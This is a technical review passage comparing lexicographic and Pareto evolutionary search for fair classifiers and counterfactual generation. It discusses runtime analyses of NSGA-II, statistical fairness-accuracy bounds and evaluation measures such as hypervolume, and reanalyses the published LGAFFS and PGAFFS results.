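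Tolerating a small loss on the first objective can bring a large gain on another. When Cheng and Nguyen made delay the first objective, allowing delay to rise by about 5 percent cut the energy cost by about 72 percent.

### Can weights reproduce a lexicographic order?

A weighted sum can rank a finite set of models exactly as a strict lexicographic order does. The weights must be so far apart that the smallest lead on one objective outweighs the largest possible combined deficit on all lower-priority objectives. If scores run from 0 to 1 and have three decimals, the smallest lead is 0.001, and for m objectives a weight of 1001^(m−i) on objective i is large enough. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018), which is about dividing jobs among machines, describes weights of the same form, B^(m−i).

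Such weights soon become impractically large as objectives are added. The largest is about 10¹² with five objectives and about 10¹⁵ with six, at which point double-precision arithmetic rounds away a difference of 0.001 on the last objective.

Smaller weights may work for one set of models but can fail when the set changes. With a weight of 15 on accuracy and 1 on each fairness score, M1 wins among the five examples. A sixth model with an accuracy of 0.799 and perfect fairness would beat M1 by 14.99 to 14.30, but the strict order would still choose M1. In Cheng and Nguyen's tests, a weighted sum with 60 percent of the weight on carbon reduced the carbon cost to $2.96, while a lexicographic order with carbon first reduced it to $2.09.

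If scores can take any real value, no weighted sum or other formula can reproduce the lexicographic ranking, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. Suppose that a function u gave every pair of accuracy and fairness scores a number, with higher numbers for pairs that rank higher. For any accuracy a, u(a, 1) would be greater than u(a, 0), so there would be an interval between them. The interval for a higher accuracy would lie entirely above the interval for a lower one, so each interval would contain a different fraction. There would have to be at least as many fractions as there are real numbers between 0 and 1, but there are fewer, so u cannot exist.

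This matters for gradient-based training, where losses vary continuously, but not for a program that compares classifiers on a fixed test set, where each score can take only finitely many values. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* replaces its strict order with a single loss that puts a penalty weight on the higher-priority objective, and proves that the two problems are approximately equivalent under certain conditions on the losses.

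### What a real search finds

LGAFFS scores at most 5,000 feature subsets in a run, and a subset it never scored may dominate the one it returns. Likewise, a model that NSGA-II never scored may dominate any model on the front it returns.

Brookhouse and Freitas write that the lexicographic approach would never select a solution with very low accuracy, but this is true only relative to the other candidates in the comparison. On the Adult Income data with age as the sensitive feature, LGAFFS still gave much lower accuracy than the full feature set.

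A genetic algorithm whose mutation can flip any bit will eventually produce the best subset, but this guarantee has little practical value. With 20 features and a 5 percent chance of flipping each bit, the chance of flipping all 20 at once is about 1 in 10²⁶. Runtime analysis gives more useful guarantees by estimating how many candidates an algorithm must score, on average, before its population covers the whole Pareto front.

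*Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) was the first such analysis of NSGA-II. One test problem is the bit-counting problem OneMinMax, whose Pareto front has n + 1 points for strings of n bits. If the population N is at least 4(n + 1), NSGA-II covers the front after on the order of N × n × log n evaluations, which matches the guarantee for much simpler algorithms. With a population of exactly n + 1, it still approximates the front well but needs time exponential in n to cover all of it.

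Zheng and Doerr proved that NSGA-II loses this guarantee with three or more objectives, even when its population is several times larger than the front. For four objectives, they split the string in half and count the zeros and ones in each half. Every string is still Pareto optimal. With 100 bits, each half has between 0 and 50 ones, so the front has 51 × 51 = 2,601 points.

Suppose the population is four times as large, 10,404, so parents and children together make 20,808 candidates. Each objective can take only 51 values, so large groups of candidates share the same score. When NSGA-II sorts the candidates by that objective, only the first and last in each group can be next to a candidate with a different score. Across the four objectives, at most 2 × 4 × 51 = 408 candidates can therefore have a crowding distance above zero. The rest tie at zero, and NSGA-II randomly picks 10,404 of them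 to remove. If the candidates were spread evenly over the front, each point would have eight copies, and about a dozen points would lose all eight in a single generation.

Zheng and Doerr proved that, with very high probability, NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the front for an exponentially long time, for populations up to any fixed multiple of the front's size. Updating the crowding distances after each removal closes the gaps when there are two objectives, but it does not help here because removing a candidate with a distance of zero leaves all the other distances unchanged.

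Zheng and Doerr note that a later analysis found that NSGA-III does not have this problem. Doerr, Ivan and Krejca (2024), in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule*, modify NSGA-II itself to address it. When candidates tie on crowding distance, their version keeps similar numbers of candidates with each combination of scores instead of choosing at random. They prove that it covers the front efficiently on OneMinMax and two other standard problems for any fixed number of objectives. The extra step takes about 15 percent as long as the sorting. The rule affects only ties, so the algorithm would still remove an isolated candidate whose crowding distance is misleadingly low.

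These theorems do not apply directly to fair classifiers, because the test problems they cover have few distinct scores and therefore many ties. They are still a reason for caution about using NSGA-II with three objectives, as *GESD* does. PGAFFS avoids this problem because it has only two objectives.

OneMinMax is easy for strict lexicographic search. If zeros come first, the number of ones never matters, because two strings with the same number of zeros also have the same number of ones. The search only has to maximize the number of zeros, which simple evolutionary algorithms do in about n log n evaluations. However, it returns only one string instead of the full Pareto front of n + 1 points.

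Cheng and Nguyen prove a runtime guarantee for lexicographic optimization with linear objectives and constraints. Their method solves one linear program per objective, so three objectives need three programs, while mapping the Pareto front with 100 sets of weights would need 100 programs. The guarantee does not extend to LGAFFS because feature selection is not a linear problem.

### A minimum level of fairness

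A lexicographic search with accuracy first limits how much accuracy the user gives up for fairness, apart from the drift that can build up over generations. It does not guarantee a minimum level of fairness. If every model within ε of the best accuracy scores 0.50 on demographic parity, the search returns a model that scores 0.50. A Pareto front includes the fairest model found, but it can also include very unfair ones, as in Njoku and colleagues' front for the German credit data.

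A user who needs a minimum can make it a constraint:

maximize accuracy, subject to fairness score j ≥ τ for every fairness measure j

Ogunleye and colleagues list this method among the classical ones and call it the ε-constraint method. In that name, ε is a limit on an objective, not a tolerance for ties.

With τ = 0.80, only M3 and M4 qualify among the five examples, and M3 is selected because it has the higher accuracy, 0.784. With τ = 0.85, M3 fails on false-positive balance, so M4 is selected, with an accuracy of 0.700. With τ = 0.99, no model qualifies, so the problem has no solution.

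Tightening a limit slightly can therefore make the other objectives much worse. Cheng and Nguyen found the same when they constrained water use alongside their ranked objectives. Cutting the water budget to 90 percent of what the system would otherwise have used raised the total cost by 2.5 percent, while cutting it to 80 percent raised the total cost by 46 percent.

The winner of a constrained search is Pareto optimal if the search breaks ties in accuracy by dominance on the fairness scores. Any model that dominated the winner would also meet the limits, so it could not be more accurate, and the tie-break rules out one that is equally accurate. Conversely, every model on the front wins under some set of limits. For example, M2 is the most accurate model that meets limits of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.795 on the three fairness scores. A constrained search can therefore find models that no weighted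 sum can single out.

A lexicographic search can do nearly the same job if it puts fairness before accuracy and treats all scores above τ as equal. LexiFlow's original targets work this way. If any models meet every limit, the search returns the most accurate of them. If none do, it still returns a model, and the order of the fairness measures determines which limits that model comes closest to meeting.

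### Guarantees from limited data

A model that meets a limit on validation data may fail to meet it among new applicants, because each score is an estimate. Search makes this worse by favoring models whose estimates happen to be too high, which is one reason Pareto fronts tend to shrink on test data.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how limited data affect the trade-off between two groups' errors. They use a linear model that predicts a numerical outcome. They measure accuracy by each group's mean squared error and unfairness by the gap between the two errors. The designer puts weight λ on one group's error and 1 − λ on the other's. With unlimited data, the designer could train the model that minimizes this weighted error. A model trained on limited data has a weighted error at least as high.

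One group's error can fall while the other's rises. Fallah and colleagues prove that, with large samples and features of a simple form, a given group does better than it would under the ideal model nearly half the time. The other group then does worse by enough to raise the weighted error. A small increase in the weighted error can therefore come with a larger shift in error from one group to the other.

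They also limit how far the groups' errors can be from those that the designer intended. For d features and a sample of n_g people from each group g, the distance is at most

C × Σ_g [ √((d + log(8/δ)) / n_g) + (d + log(8/δ)) / n_g ]

with a probability of almost 1 − δ if the samples are large enough. The constant C depends on the population but not on the sample sizes. The bound holds for all values of λ at once, so the designer can look at the whole estimated front before choosing a point on it.

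When the samples are large, the square-root term makes up most of the bound, so halving the bound takes about four times as many people from each group. The smaller group contributes more to the bound. For the bank, the square root for the 2,000 young applicants is about 1.7 times as large as the one for the 6,000 experienced applicants. The theorem covers linear regression, so it does not bound the error of a front of random forests that NSGA-II found.

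A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a larger sample does not reveal the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that, without assumptions about how the bank chose its borrowers, the data only partly determine a model's errors and the front. The data fully determine the front if, among people with the same recorded features, repayment does not depend on whether the bank granted the loan.

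Even without that assumption, the data can sometimes show that a model is not on the front. Liu and colleagues prove this when accuracy is measured by classification error and fairness by equal acceptance rates. In such cases they can construct another model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

Limited data also affect lexicographic and Pareto comparison differently. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how many samples an algorithm needs to find the right answer under each. The right answer is the single best option under the lexicographic order and the full set of non-dominated options under Pareto dominance. Each sample gives one option a noisy score on each of the M objectives, and the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 1.

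If the algorithm may be wrong with probability δ, the expected number of samples is at least T × (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ) / δ). For δ = 0.05, this is about 2.65 × T. T measures the difficulty of the problem, and for two options

T = 8 / D²

Here D is the distance between the true differences in score and the nearest differences that would change the answer. Xue and colleagues prove that neither kind of comparison is always easier:

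| How the two options differ | T for Pareto | T for lexicographic |
|---|---|---|
| Each leads by Δ on half of the M objectives, with M even and at least 4 | 16 / (MΔ²) | 8 / Δ² |
| One leads by 1 on all objectives except the last, where it leads by g, with g below 1 | 8 / g² | 8 |

When each of two options leads on half of the M objectives, neither dominates the other. The Pareto answer changes only if one option loses its lead on all M/2 of its objectives, so D² = MΔ²/2. The lexicographic answer changes if the lead on just the first objective reverses, so D² = Δ². Finding the lexicographic answer therefore takes M/2 times as many samples, which is five times as many for ten objectives.

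An option that leads on every objective is the right answer under both rules. A Pareto comparison must still confirm the small lead g on the last objective, because the other option would join the front if it were ahead there. A lexicographic comparison needs only the first objective. If g = 0.1, T is 800 for Pareto and 8 for lexicographic, so the minimum number of samples is about 2,120 for Pareto and 21 for lexicographic.

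A strict lexicographic order is hard to apply when models have nearly the same accuracy, as the best models in a search often do. Adding a tolerance ε only shifts the difficulty, because the algorithm must then determine whether a difference in accuracy is just below or just above ε.

Xue and colleagues also built test cases from ratings of four language models on five criteria. Few pairs of models had the evenly divided leads that make the Pareto answer easy to find. Their theory also assumes that an algorithm can keep drawing new, independent samples. A search for fair classifiers usually scores thousands of candidates on the same few hundred or few thousand records. The formulas therefore show which comparisons are hard, but not how many records a bank needs.

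## What happened when the two were tested against each other?

Only one published study, the 2023 comparison of LGAFFS with PGAFFS, appears to test lexicographic and Pareto search against each other on fair classification. Its LGAFFS scores match those in the 2022 paper to four decimal places. Genetic algorithms make random choices, so a new run would almost certainly have given slightly different scores, and the 2023 study must have reused the 2022 LGAFFS results.

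### LGAFFS against simpler methods

In 2022, Brookhouse and Freitas ran LGAFFS on seven datasets, the smallest covering 396 mathematics students and the largest 48,842 people in the Adult Income census data. Pairing each dataset with each of its sensitive features gives 21 problems. Twelve of these come from two sets of school results, for mathematics and Portuguese, where the sensitive features are age, sex, relationship status, the quality of family relationships, and alcohol use on weekdays and at weekends.

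For each problem, Brookhouse and Freitas trained separate random forests on all the features, on those chosen by LGAFFS, and on those chosen by forward selection, a greedy method that considers only accuracy. The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of the wins as well as their number.

| Measure | LGAFFS against all features: wins–losses | p | LGAFFS against forward selection: wins–losses | p |
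|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10–11 | 0.94 | 12–9 | 0.17 |
| Demographic parity | 13–8 | 0.063 | 15–6 | 0.006 |
| Consistency | 6–15 | 0.073 | 16–5 | 0.059 |
| False-positive balance | 15–6 | 0.009 | 15–6 | 0.042 |
| False-negative balance | 13–8 | 0.18 | 15–6 | 0.030 |

LGAFFS was significantly fairer in four of the eight fairness comparisons, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The gains are modest. False-positive balance rose by an average of 0.025 compared with using all features, and consistency tended to fall. None of the fairness differences would remain significant under a strict correction for eight tests, because the smallest p-value was 0.00634 and the correction requires one below 0.00625.

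Although the score on accuracy was even overall, LGAFFS beat the full feature set on 10 of the 14 problems with 1,000 records or fewer and lost on all seven of the larger ones. This makes sense if dropping features helps mainly when there are too few records to learn which features are useless.

Many of the differences on small datasets are also within the range of chance. A forest that uses every feature should be equally accurate whichever sensitive feature is under study, since accuracy does not depend on how people are grouped. Yet its six accuracy scores range from 0.891 to 0.907 for the students of mathematics and from 0.783 to 0.804 for the students of Portuguese. On 11 of these 12 problems, the accuracy of LGAFFS and that of the full feature set differed by about 0.02 or less.

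### The Adult Income result for age

The largest loss of accuracy came on the Adult Income data with age as the sensitive feature.

| Adult Income, age | All features | Forward selection | LGAFFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.648 |
| Demographic parity | 0.756 | 0.797 | 0.849 |
| Consistency | 0.789 | 0.814 | 0.866 |
| False-positive balance | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.952 |
| False-negative balance | 0.642 | 0.831 | 0.919 |

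LGAFFS returned the model that was fairest on every measure but by far the least accurate. It was 11 points less accurate than the model that used every feature, although accuracy was supposed to come first and the tolerance was only one point.

The search space was too small to explain this. The dataset has 14 features and so 16,383 possible subsets, of which LGAFFS can score up to 5,000 in a run. Forward selection scored at most 105 subsets and found a model with an accuracy of 0.748. LGAFFS reached 0.741 and 0.742 on the same data with race and sex as the sensitive features, so it could find accurate subsets. Misleading validation scores are also an unlikely cause, because the training data contain more than 30,000 records.

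Drift, the small loss of accuracy that can build up over the generations, fits the figures better. Ten steps of 0.01 would take accuracy from 0.742 to about 0.64. The lexicographic search always returns a model within 0.01 of the most accurate one in the last population, so the whole population must have lost its accurate subsets. Giving up accuracy could also improve fairness more for age than for race or sex, because false-negative balance with all features was 0.642 for age, 0.900 for race and 0.911 for sex.

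Chance may also have played a part. Adult Income is the one dataset that Brookhouse and Freitas did not test by ten-fold cross-validation, so a single bad run would determine the whole result. They have published their code, so anyone could check by recording the best accuracy in each generation.

### How the 2023 comparison worked

To make the comparison as even as possible, Brookhouse and Freitas gave PGAFFS the same accuracy measure, four fairness measures and ramped initialization as LGAFFS. Both algorithms use LGAFFS's 2022 settings for tournaments, crossover, mutation, internal cross-validation and the number of generations. The population is 101, although the 2022 paper gives 100, because its procedure copies one elite model and then adds children in pairs, which makes 101 from the second generation onward.

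LGAFFS still combines the fairness measures by a vote and PGAFFS by an average, and the two algorithms use different forms of elitism.

Because PGAFFS returns a set of models and LGAFFS only one, Brookhouse and Freitas compared them in two ways. For a user who puts accuracy first, they used LGAFFS's elitism rule to pick one model from each PGAFFS front. For a user with no priorities, they compared the LGAFFS model with every model on the PGAFFS front and counted how often one dominated the other.

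### Accuracy first

When each Pareto front was reduced to a single model, LGAFFS was more accurate on 18 of the 21 problems (p = 0.0013). It was fairer on 11 of the 21 by each of the four fairness measures, but none of these differences was significant (p-values from 0.11 to about 0.8). Brookhouse and Freitas conclude that LGAFFS gained accuracy without sacrificing fairness. They suggest that PGAFFS did worse because it spread its search over the whole front, which was their original objection to Pareto search.

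LGAFFS led PGAFFS in accuracy by an average of 0.069. One problem, mathematics students grouped by weekday drinking, adds a lot to this average, because PGAFFS scored 0.453 on it and LGAFFS 0.895. Without that problem, the average lead is 0.050.

The 21 problems are not independent, since 12 of them come from two small datasets. Averaging the accuracies within each dataset gives a more cautious test. LGAFFS then has the higher average accuracy on all seven datasets. If the two algorithms were equally good, one or the other would win all seven only about 1.6 percent of the time.

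LGAFFS also did slightly better on the fairness score that PGAFFS was designed to maximize, the mean of the four measures, scoring higher on 13 of the 21 problems.

However, in the 2022 results, the forest that used all the features, with no search, was also more accurate than the chosen PGAFFS model on 18 of the 21 problems. The accuracy result therefore reflects the weakness of PGAFFS as much as the strength of LGAFFS, which only matched the full feature set.

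### No priorities

The table below totals the dominance counts across the individual problems. The last column shows the share of PGAFFS models that were at least as accurate as the LGAFFS model.

| Dataset (problems) | PGAFFS models that the LGAFFS model dominates | PGAFFS models that dominate it | Neither | At least as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (3) | 321 | 0 | 429 | 24% |
| German credit (2) | 118 | 0 | 652 | 12% |
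| Students, mathematics (6) | 69 | 26 | 825 | 10% |
| Students, Portuguese (6) | 275 | 28 | 1,747 | 21% |
| Communities (1) | 17 | 1 | 82 | 61% |
| Credit card default (1) | 9 | 1 | 210 | 14% |
| Recidivism (2) | 100 | 0 | 260 | 4% |
| **Total** | **909** | **56** | **4,205** | **18%** |

In 81 percent of the comparisons, neither model dominated the other. In the rest, the LGAFFS model dominated 16 times as often as the PGAFFS model. On ten of the 21 problems, no PGAFFS model dominated the LGAFFS model.

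This result is surprising because LGAFFS was not designed to cover the Pareto front, and it is the best evidence that LGAFFS searched more efficiently. It doesn't show that LGAFFS is better for users without priorities. They want a choice of trade-offs, which one model cannot offer even if it dominates a few of the alternatives.

The counts are also less independent than they look. On 20 of the 21 problems, the number of PGAFFS models exceeds the population of 101, so the models cannot all come from the final population of one run. All 21 numbers are also multiples of ten. This suggests that each problem had one front of 10 to 45 models, and that Brookhouse and Freitas counted each model once for each of ten test folds. In that case, the 5,170 comparisons involve only 517 different models.

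### Some LGAFFS results stand beside the wrong sensitive feature

In ten of the 21 rows of the 2023 results, the LGAFFS figures match those from 2022 but appear next to a different sensitive feature. For example, the 2022 figures for Adult Income with race appear in the 2023 row for sex, and vice versa. The other eight rows cover weekend drinking, family relationships, relationship status and sex in each of the two student datasets. The figures are in the same order in both papers but the row labels are not, so the most likely cause is a copying error.

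The 2022 labels are probably correct, judging by the Adult Income rows. In 2022, demographic parity was lower for sex than for race, both with all features (0.815 against 0.896) and with LGAFFS (0.850 against 0.936). The 2023 PGAFFS scores follow the same pattern (0.808 against 0.947), and only the 2023 LGAFFS scores show the reverse.

Pairing the results by the 2022 labels hardly changes the comparison:

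| Measure | LGAFFS wins–losses, as published | After re-pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18–3 | 18–3 |
| Demographic parity | 11–10 | 12–9 |
| Consistency | 11–10 | 11–10 |
| False-positive balance | 11–10 | 11–10 |
| False-negative balance | 11–10 | 11–10 |

The p-value for accuracy rises only from 0.0013 to 0.0015. On the mean of the four fairness measures, LGAFFS's lead grows from 13–8 to 14–7.

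The dominance counts are harder to correct, because the published totals don't show which LGAFFS model the program used in those ten rows. In the 11 unaffected rows, LGAFFS models dominated 411 PGAFFS models and were dominated by 6. That is even more lopsided than the table as a whole, so the mislabeling did not create the pattern.

### One test fold against ten

The two algorithms also seem to have been tested differently. Many of the PGAFFS fairness scores are simple fractions, such as 3/13 (0.2308) and 7/12 (0.5833) for false-positive balance in the student data, and averages over ten folds would rarely be so simple.

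The consistency scores also suggest that the PGAFFS results come from a single test fold. They are all multiples of 1/200 for the mathematics students, 1/325 for the Portuguese students and 1/500 for German credit. A tenth of each dataset is about 40, 65 and 100 people, and comparing each person with five neighbors gives 200, 325 and 500 comparisons. The LGAFFS scores don't follow this pattern, as expected from averages over ten folds.

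If this reading is correct, the PGAFFS scores for the smaller datasets are very noisy. The weekday-drinking score of 0.453, for example, comes from about 40 students. This noise does not favor either algorithm on a given problem. But if all six problems in a student dataset used the same fold, an unusually difficult set of 40 or 65 students would have lowered all six PGAFFS scores.

The noise matters most for the two balance scores, which can depend on a handful of cases in a small fold. The significance test could easily miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two algorithms are equally fair. The accuracy result is more reliable on the large datasets. LGAFFS led by 0.17 on credit card default. Even one fold of that dataset has 3,000 records, and a gap that large is not due to the choice of fold.

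### Did the filter choose the right model?

The credit card result raises a different problem. According to the dominance table, 31 of the 220 PGAFFS models were at least as accurate as the LGAFFS model, which scored 0.590. But the model the filter chose to represent PGAFFS scored only 0.421. A filter that puts accuracy first should have chosen one of those 31, or a model about as accurate. Its internal accuracy estimates would have come from about 27,000 training records, so they should not have been off by 0.17.

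On Communities, 61 percent of the PGAFFS models were at least as accurate as the LGAFFS model, but the chosen PGAFFS model was slightly less accurate (0.825 against 0.830), so the problem counts as a win for LGAFFS. The same happened with Portuguese students grouped by weekday drinking, where 54 percent were at least as accurate. At least one PGAFFS model matched the accuracy of the LGAFFS model on 17 of the 18 problems that LGAFFS won.

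Some of this is expected. The model that looks best on the training data may not be best on the test data, and if the counts cover ten folds, some models would match LGAFFS's average only on an easy fold. Neither effect explains the credit card result. The chosen model may have come from one unusually poor run, while the count covers others.

The 18–3 score therefore measures PGAFFS and the filter together. It is evidence that putting accuracy first during the search works better than running this version of NSGA-II and applying the same priority afterwards. It doesn't show that the PGAFFS fronts lacked accurate models.

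### Lexicographic and Pareto search for counterfactuals

Freitas and Gabriel Doyle-Finch ran a second comparison of lexicographic and Pareto search in 2025, on a different problem. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* describes a search for small changes to a rejected person's data that would lead a classifier to accept them. The Pareto method is MOC, an existing algorithm based on NSGA-II, and it has four objectives:

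- Validity: the classifier accepts the changed case.
- Distance: the changes are small.
- Sparsity: few features change.
- Plausibility: the changed case resembles a real one in the training data.

The lexicographic version ranks validity first and plausibility last. Doyle-Finch and Freitas ran it with distance second and sparsity third, then with those two swapped, using a tolerance of 0.01 both times. They changed only how MOC selects parents and chooses the final answer, and kept its other steps, including a survival step that favors isolated candidates. All versions used a population of 20, the same number of generations, and settings that MOC's developers had tuned for MOC.

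Doyle-Finch and Freitas compared the two methods on five datasets and three types of classifier (neural networks, random forests and support vector machines), with about 50 rejected people for each of the 15 combinations. They ran each combination with two definitions of validity. The stricter one also rewards resilience, meaning that the classifier still accepts people who go further than the advice, for example by earning more than the suggested salary.

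| Average over all 30 settings | Pareto | Lexicographic, distance second | Lexicographic, sparsity second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 45% | 94% | 94% |
| Distance from the person's data | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| Features changed | 1.86 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Distance from the nearest real case | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.069 |

Lower is better for distance, sparsity and plausibility. The lexicographic search did much better on validity and slightly better on sparsity. Doyle-Finch and Freitas call the other differences small, but the lexicographic answers were about 40 percent farther from the person's data and 60 percent farther from a real case.

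The 45 percent is an average over all the answers the Pareto search returned. The search returned nearly 70 per person, so about 30 were valid. A user can find these by running the classifier once on each answer. However, the Pareto averages for distance and plausibility include the invalid answers, which may be close to the original data because they change too little to alter the decision.

Ranking validity first did not guarantee valid answers. For support vector machines on the FICO credit data, only 42 to 43 percent of the lexicographic answers were valid under the simpler definition. In several other settings, the tolerance seems to explain the invalid answers. For random forests on the same data, about a quarter of the lexicographic answers were invalid, but the average shortfall over all the answers was only 0.001, so the invalid ones must have missed the required probability of 0.5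 by well under 0.01 on average. With the tolerance, an answer that close ties with a valid one on validity and can then win on distance or sparsity.

The stricter definition mostly prevents this. A valid answer with full resilience scores a whole point better than a near miss, so the two no longer tie. Under it, the average share of lexicographic answers that were valid rose from 89 to 98 percent. A zero tolerance on validity should have a similar effect, because validity is a yes-or-no requirement.

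The dominance results were the reverse of those in 2023. Lexicographic answers dominated Pareto answers in 0.5 percent of comparisons, while Pareto answers dominated lexicographic ones in 8 to 9 percent, an average of about six dominating answers per person. When Doyle-Finch and Freitas compared the same pairs by the lexicographic rule, the lexicographic answers won 82 to 88 percent of comparisons.

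The reversal may have occurred because a counterfactual's scores are exact, since the classifier is already fixed, while a feature subset's scores are estimates, so a model on the Pareto front in training can fall behind on test data. The methods also differ in other ways, including the number of objectives in the Pareto search, so the two studies don't show which factor matters.

### Lexicase selection against NSGA-II

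No one appears to have published a later test of lexicographic against Pareto search on fair classifiers as of late 2026, and Freitas is an author of both existing comparisons. The closest independent evidence is about lexicase selection, which also compares candidates on one criterion after another but orders the criteria at random.

*Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers* compared lexicase selection with NSGA-II on four datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 50 times. It scored each set of models by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of the accuracy–fairness chart that the set dominates. Lexicase selection clearly beat NSGA-II (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³), and so did random search. NSGA-II did no better than ordinary tournament selection without a fairness objective.

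The test was not quite even, though, because NSGA-II's fairness objective ignored combined subgroups, while the final score depended on the worst gap in any subgroup that an auditing program could find. La Cava and Moore suggest giving NSGA-II the auditor's measure as its objective, but this would require training an additional model for every candidate in every generation.

*Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports a similar result outside fairness, in a search for formulas that predict a number. Lexicase selection did better than NSGA-II's dominance tournaments on 13 datasets and worse on 5. Against a different Pareto method, which takes parents from a random tenth of the population, lexicase selection did better on 10 and worse on 2, but the Pareto method was much faster. According to the paper, Pareto methods compare formulas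 by overall scores and so favor generalists, while lexicase selection also keeps specialists. Lexicase selection's advantage comes from its random orders, so it does not carry over to a search like LGAFFS that always puts accuracy first.

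## Why is it hard to compare them on equal terms?

Lexicographic search returns a single model and Pareto search returns a set of models, so comparing them means putting both on one scale. Every way of doing this assumes something about what the user wants. The search budget, the test data and the choice of datasets can also favor one method or exaggerate the result. Most of these problems can be at least partly fixed.

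### One model against a set

Brookhouse and Freitas applied LGAFFS's selection rule to each PGAFFS front to get one model from each method. This favors LGAFFS, which used the rule throughout its search. Li, Chen and Yao (2020) raise a related objection in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, which reviews 95 studies. They ask why user preferences that are clear enough to pick one solution at the end are not built into the search from the start. Brookhouse and Freitas also counted how often one method's models dominated the other's, which needs no selection rule, but neither model dominated in 81 percent of those comparisons.

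Averaging each objective over the whole front does not work either. M1 and M2 have an average accuracy of 0.796. Adding M3 and M4 lowers the average to 0.769, although the user has lost nothing and gained two options. Li and colleagues give an example in which one set has worse averages than another on both objectives but still dominates it.

One way to compare the two methods on equal terms is to have both return a set of models. LGAFFS scores about 5,000 feature subsets in a run, and if the program stores all the scores, it can pick out the non-dominated subsets afterwards. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, note that this works for any search, even a random one. The stored set from a lexicographic search would probably have many models near the highest accuracy and few elsewhere, and plotting both fronts would show where each method is stronger.

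Another remedy is to simulate the users. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, builds on an older measure called R2, which draws many preferences at random, finds the best available model for each, and averages the results:

R2 = (1 / m) · Σᵢ minⱼ U(model j, preference i)

Here m is the number of preferences and U is a loss, so lower is better. A single model counts as a set of one.

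The loss can be a weighted sum, but then R2 gives no credit for models in a dent of the front, such as M2. The Chebyshev loss avoids this. It multiplies a model's shortfall from the best score on each objective by that objective's weight and takes the largest result. With accuracy and mean fairness as the objectives, two users would fare as follows:

| Weight on accuracy | Loss with M2 alone | Lowest loss with M1, M3 and M4 |
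|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0875 | 0.0500 (M4) |
| 0.95 | 0.0088 | 0.0103 (M1) |

The user who cares almost only about accuracy does better with M2 alone, and the other user does better with the set. So R2 still depends on which preferences the evaluator samples, but the evaluator has to state those preferences.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

The most common score for a whole front is its hypervolume, the size of the region that the front dominates. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains that a fixed reference point marks where this region ends. With two objectives, a single model dominates a rectangle:

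Hypervolume = (accuracy − r₁) × (fairness − r₂)

A model that is worse than the reference point (r₁, r₂) on either objective scores zero. The hypervolume of several models is the area covered by the rectangles between each model and the reference point, counting overlaps once. Its main advantage is that, if the reference point is low enough, a set that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume.

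| | Reference point (0.5, 0.5) | Reference point (0.75, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 alone | 0.080 | 0.0133 |
| M2 alone | 0.087 | 0.0125 |
| M3 alone | 0.098 | 0.0117 |
| M4 alone | 0.095 | 0 |
| All four | 0.128 | 0.0162 |

With a reference point of (0.5, 0.5), M4 has a higher hypervolume than M2. With (0.75, 0.5), M4 scores zero and the ranking follows accuracy. Raising the first coordinate treats any accuracy below 0.75 as worthless, so it sets a priority even though it is presented as a technical setting. Li and colleagues found no explanation of how the reference point was chosen in 23 of the 48 studies they reviewed that used hypervolume.

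A reference point also cannot replace a lexicographic tolerance. Suppose an evaluator sets the reference point at an accuracy of 0.79, one percentage point below the best. M1 then scores 0.0027 and M2 scores 0.0006, because M2's accuracy is barely above 0.79. But a bank that treats the two as equally accurate would choose M2 because it is fairer.

Hypervolume also barely changes when a Pareto search misses M2, the model this bank wants. Measured from (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.1280 for all four models and 0.1278 without M2. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in configuring software products, where a product must first of all be valid. Researchers there often compare searches by hypervolume, which can give a good score to invalid products that do well on the other objectives.

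An evaluator who uses hypervolume should report it from several reference points and say which users each one represents.

### A framework with five measures

*A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) combines hypervolume with four other measures: the number of non-dominated models, their share of all the system's models, how evenly they are spaced, and how much of each objective's range they cover. The overall score is the area of the pentagon that the five scores form on a radar chart, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The framework accepts any number of fairness measures, and the paper tests it on three sets of medical images.

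One of their simulations resembles the comparison of lexicographic and Pareto search. It compares a single fixed model with a user-tunable system that offers eight non-dominated models.

| | Fixed model | Tunable system |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Number of non-dominated models (relative to the larger set) | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Share that are non-dominated | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Evenness of spacing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
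| Spread | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Chart area | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Özbulak and colleagues conclude from the areas that the tunable system is better overall, but they also write that hypervolume is more reliable when the two measures disagree. The area is a poor way to judge a lexicographic search, because a single model always scores zero on spread and can score little on number.

The area also depends on the order of the axes. The scaled area is the average of five products, each multiplying the scores on two neighboring axes. On a set of chest X-rays, the published areas are 0.29 for the first system and 0.26 for the second. If the axes ran in the order spread, hypervolume, evenness, share and number, the same scores would give 0.249 and 0.257, so the second system would have the larger area. The five measures are more useful separately than combined into an area.

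### The same budget buys different things

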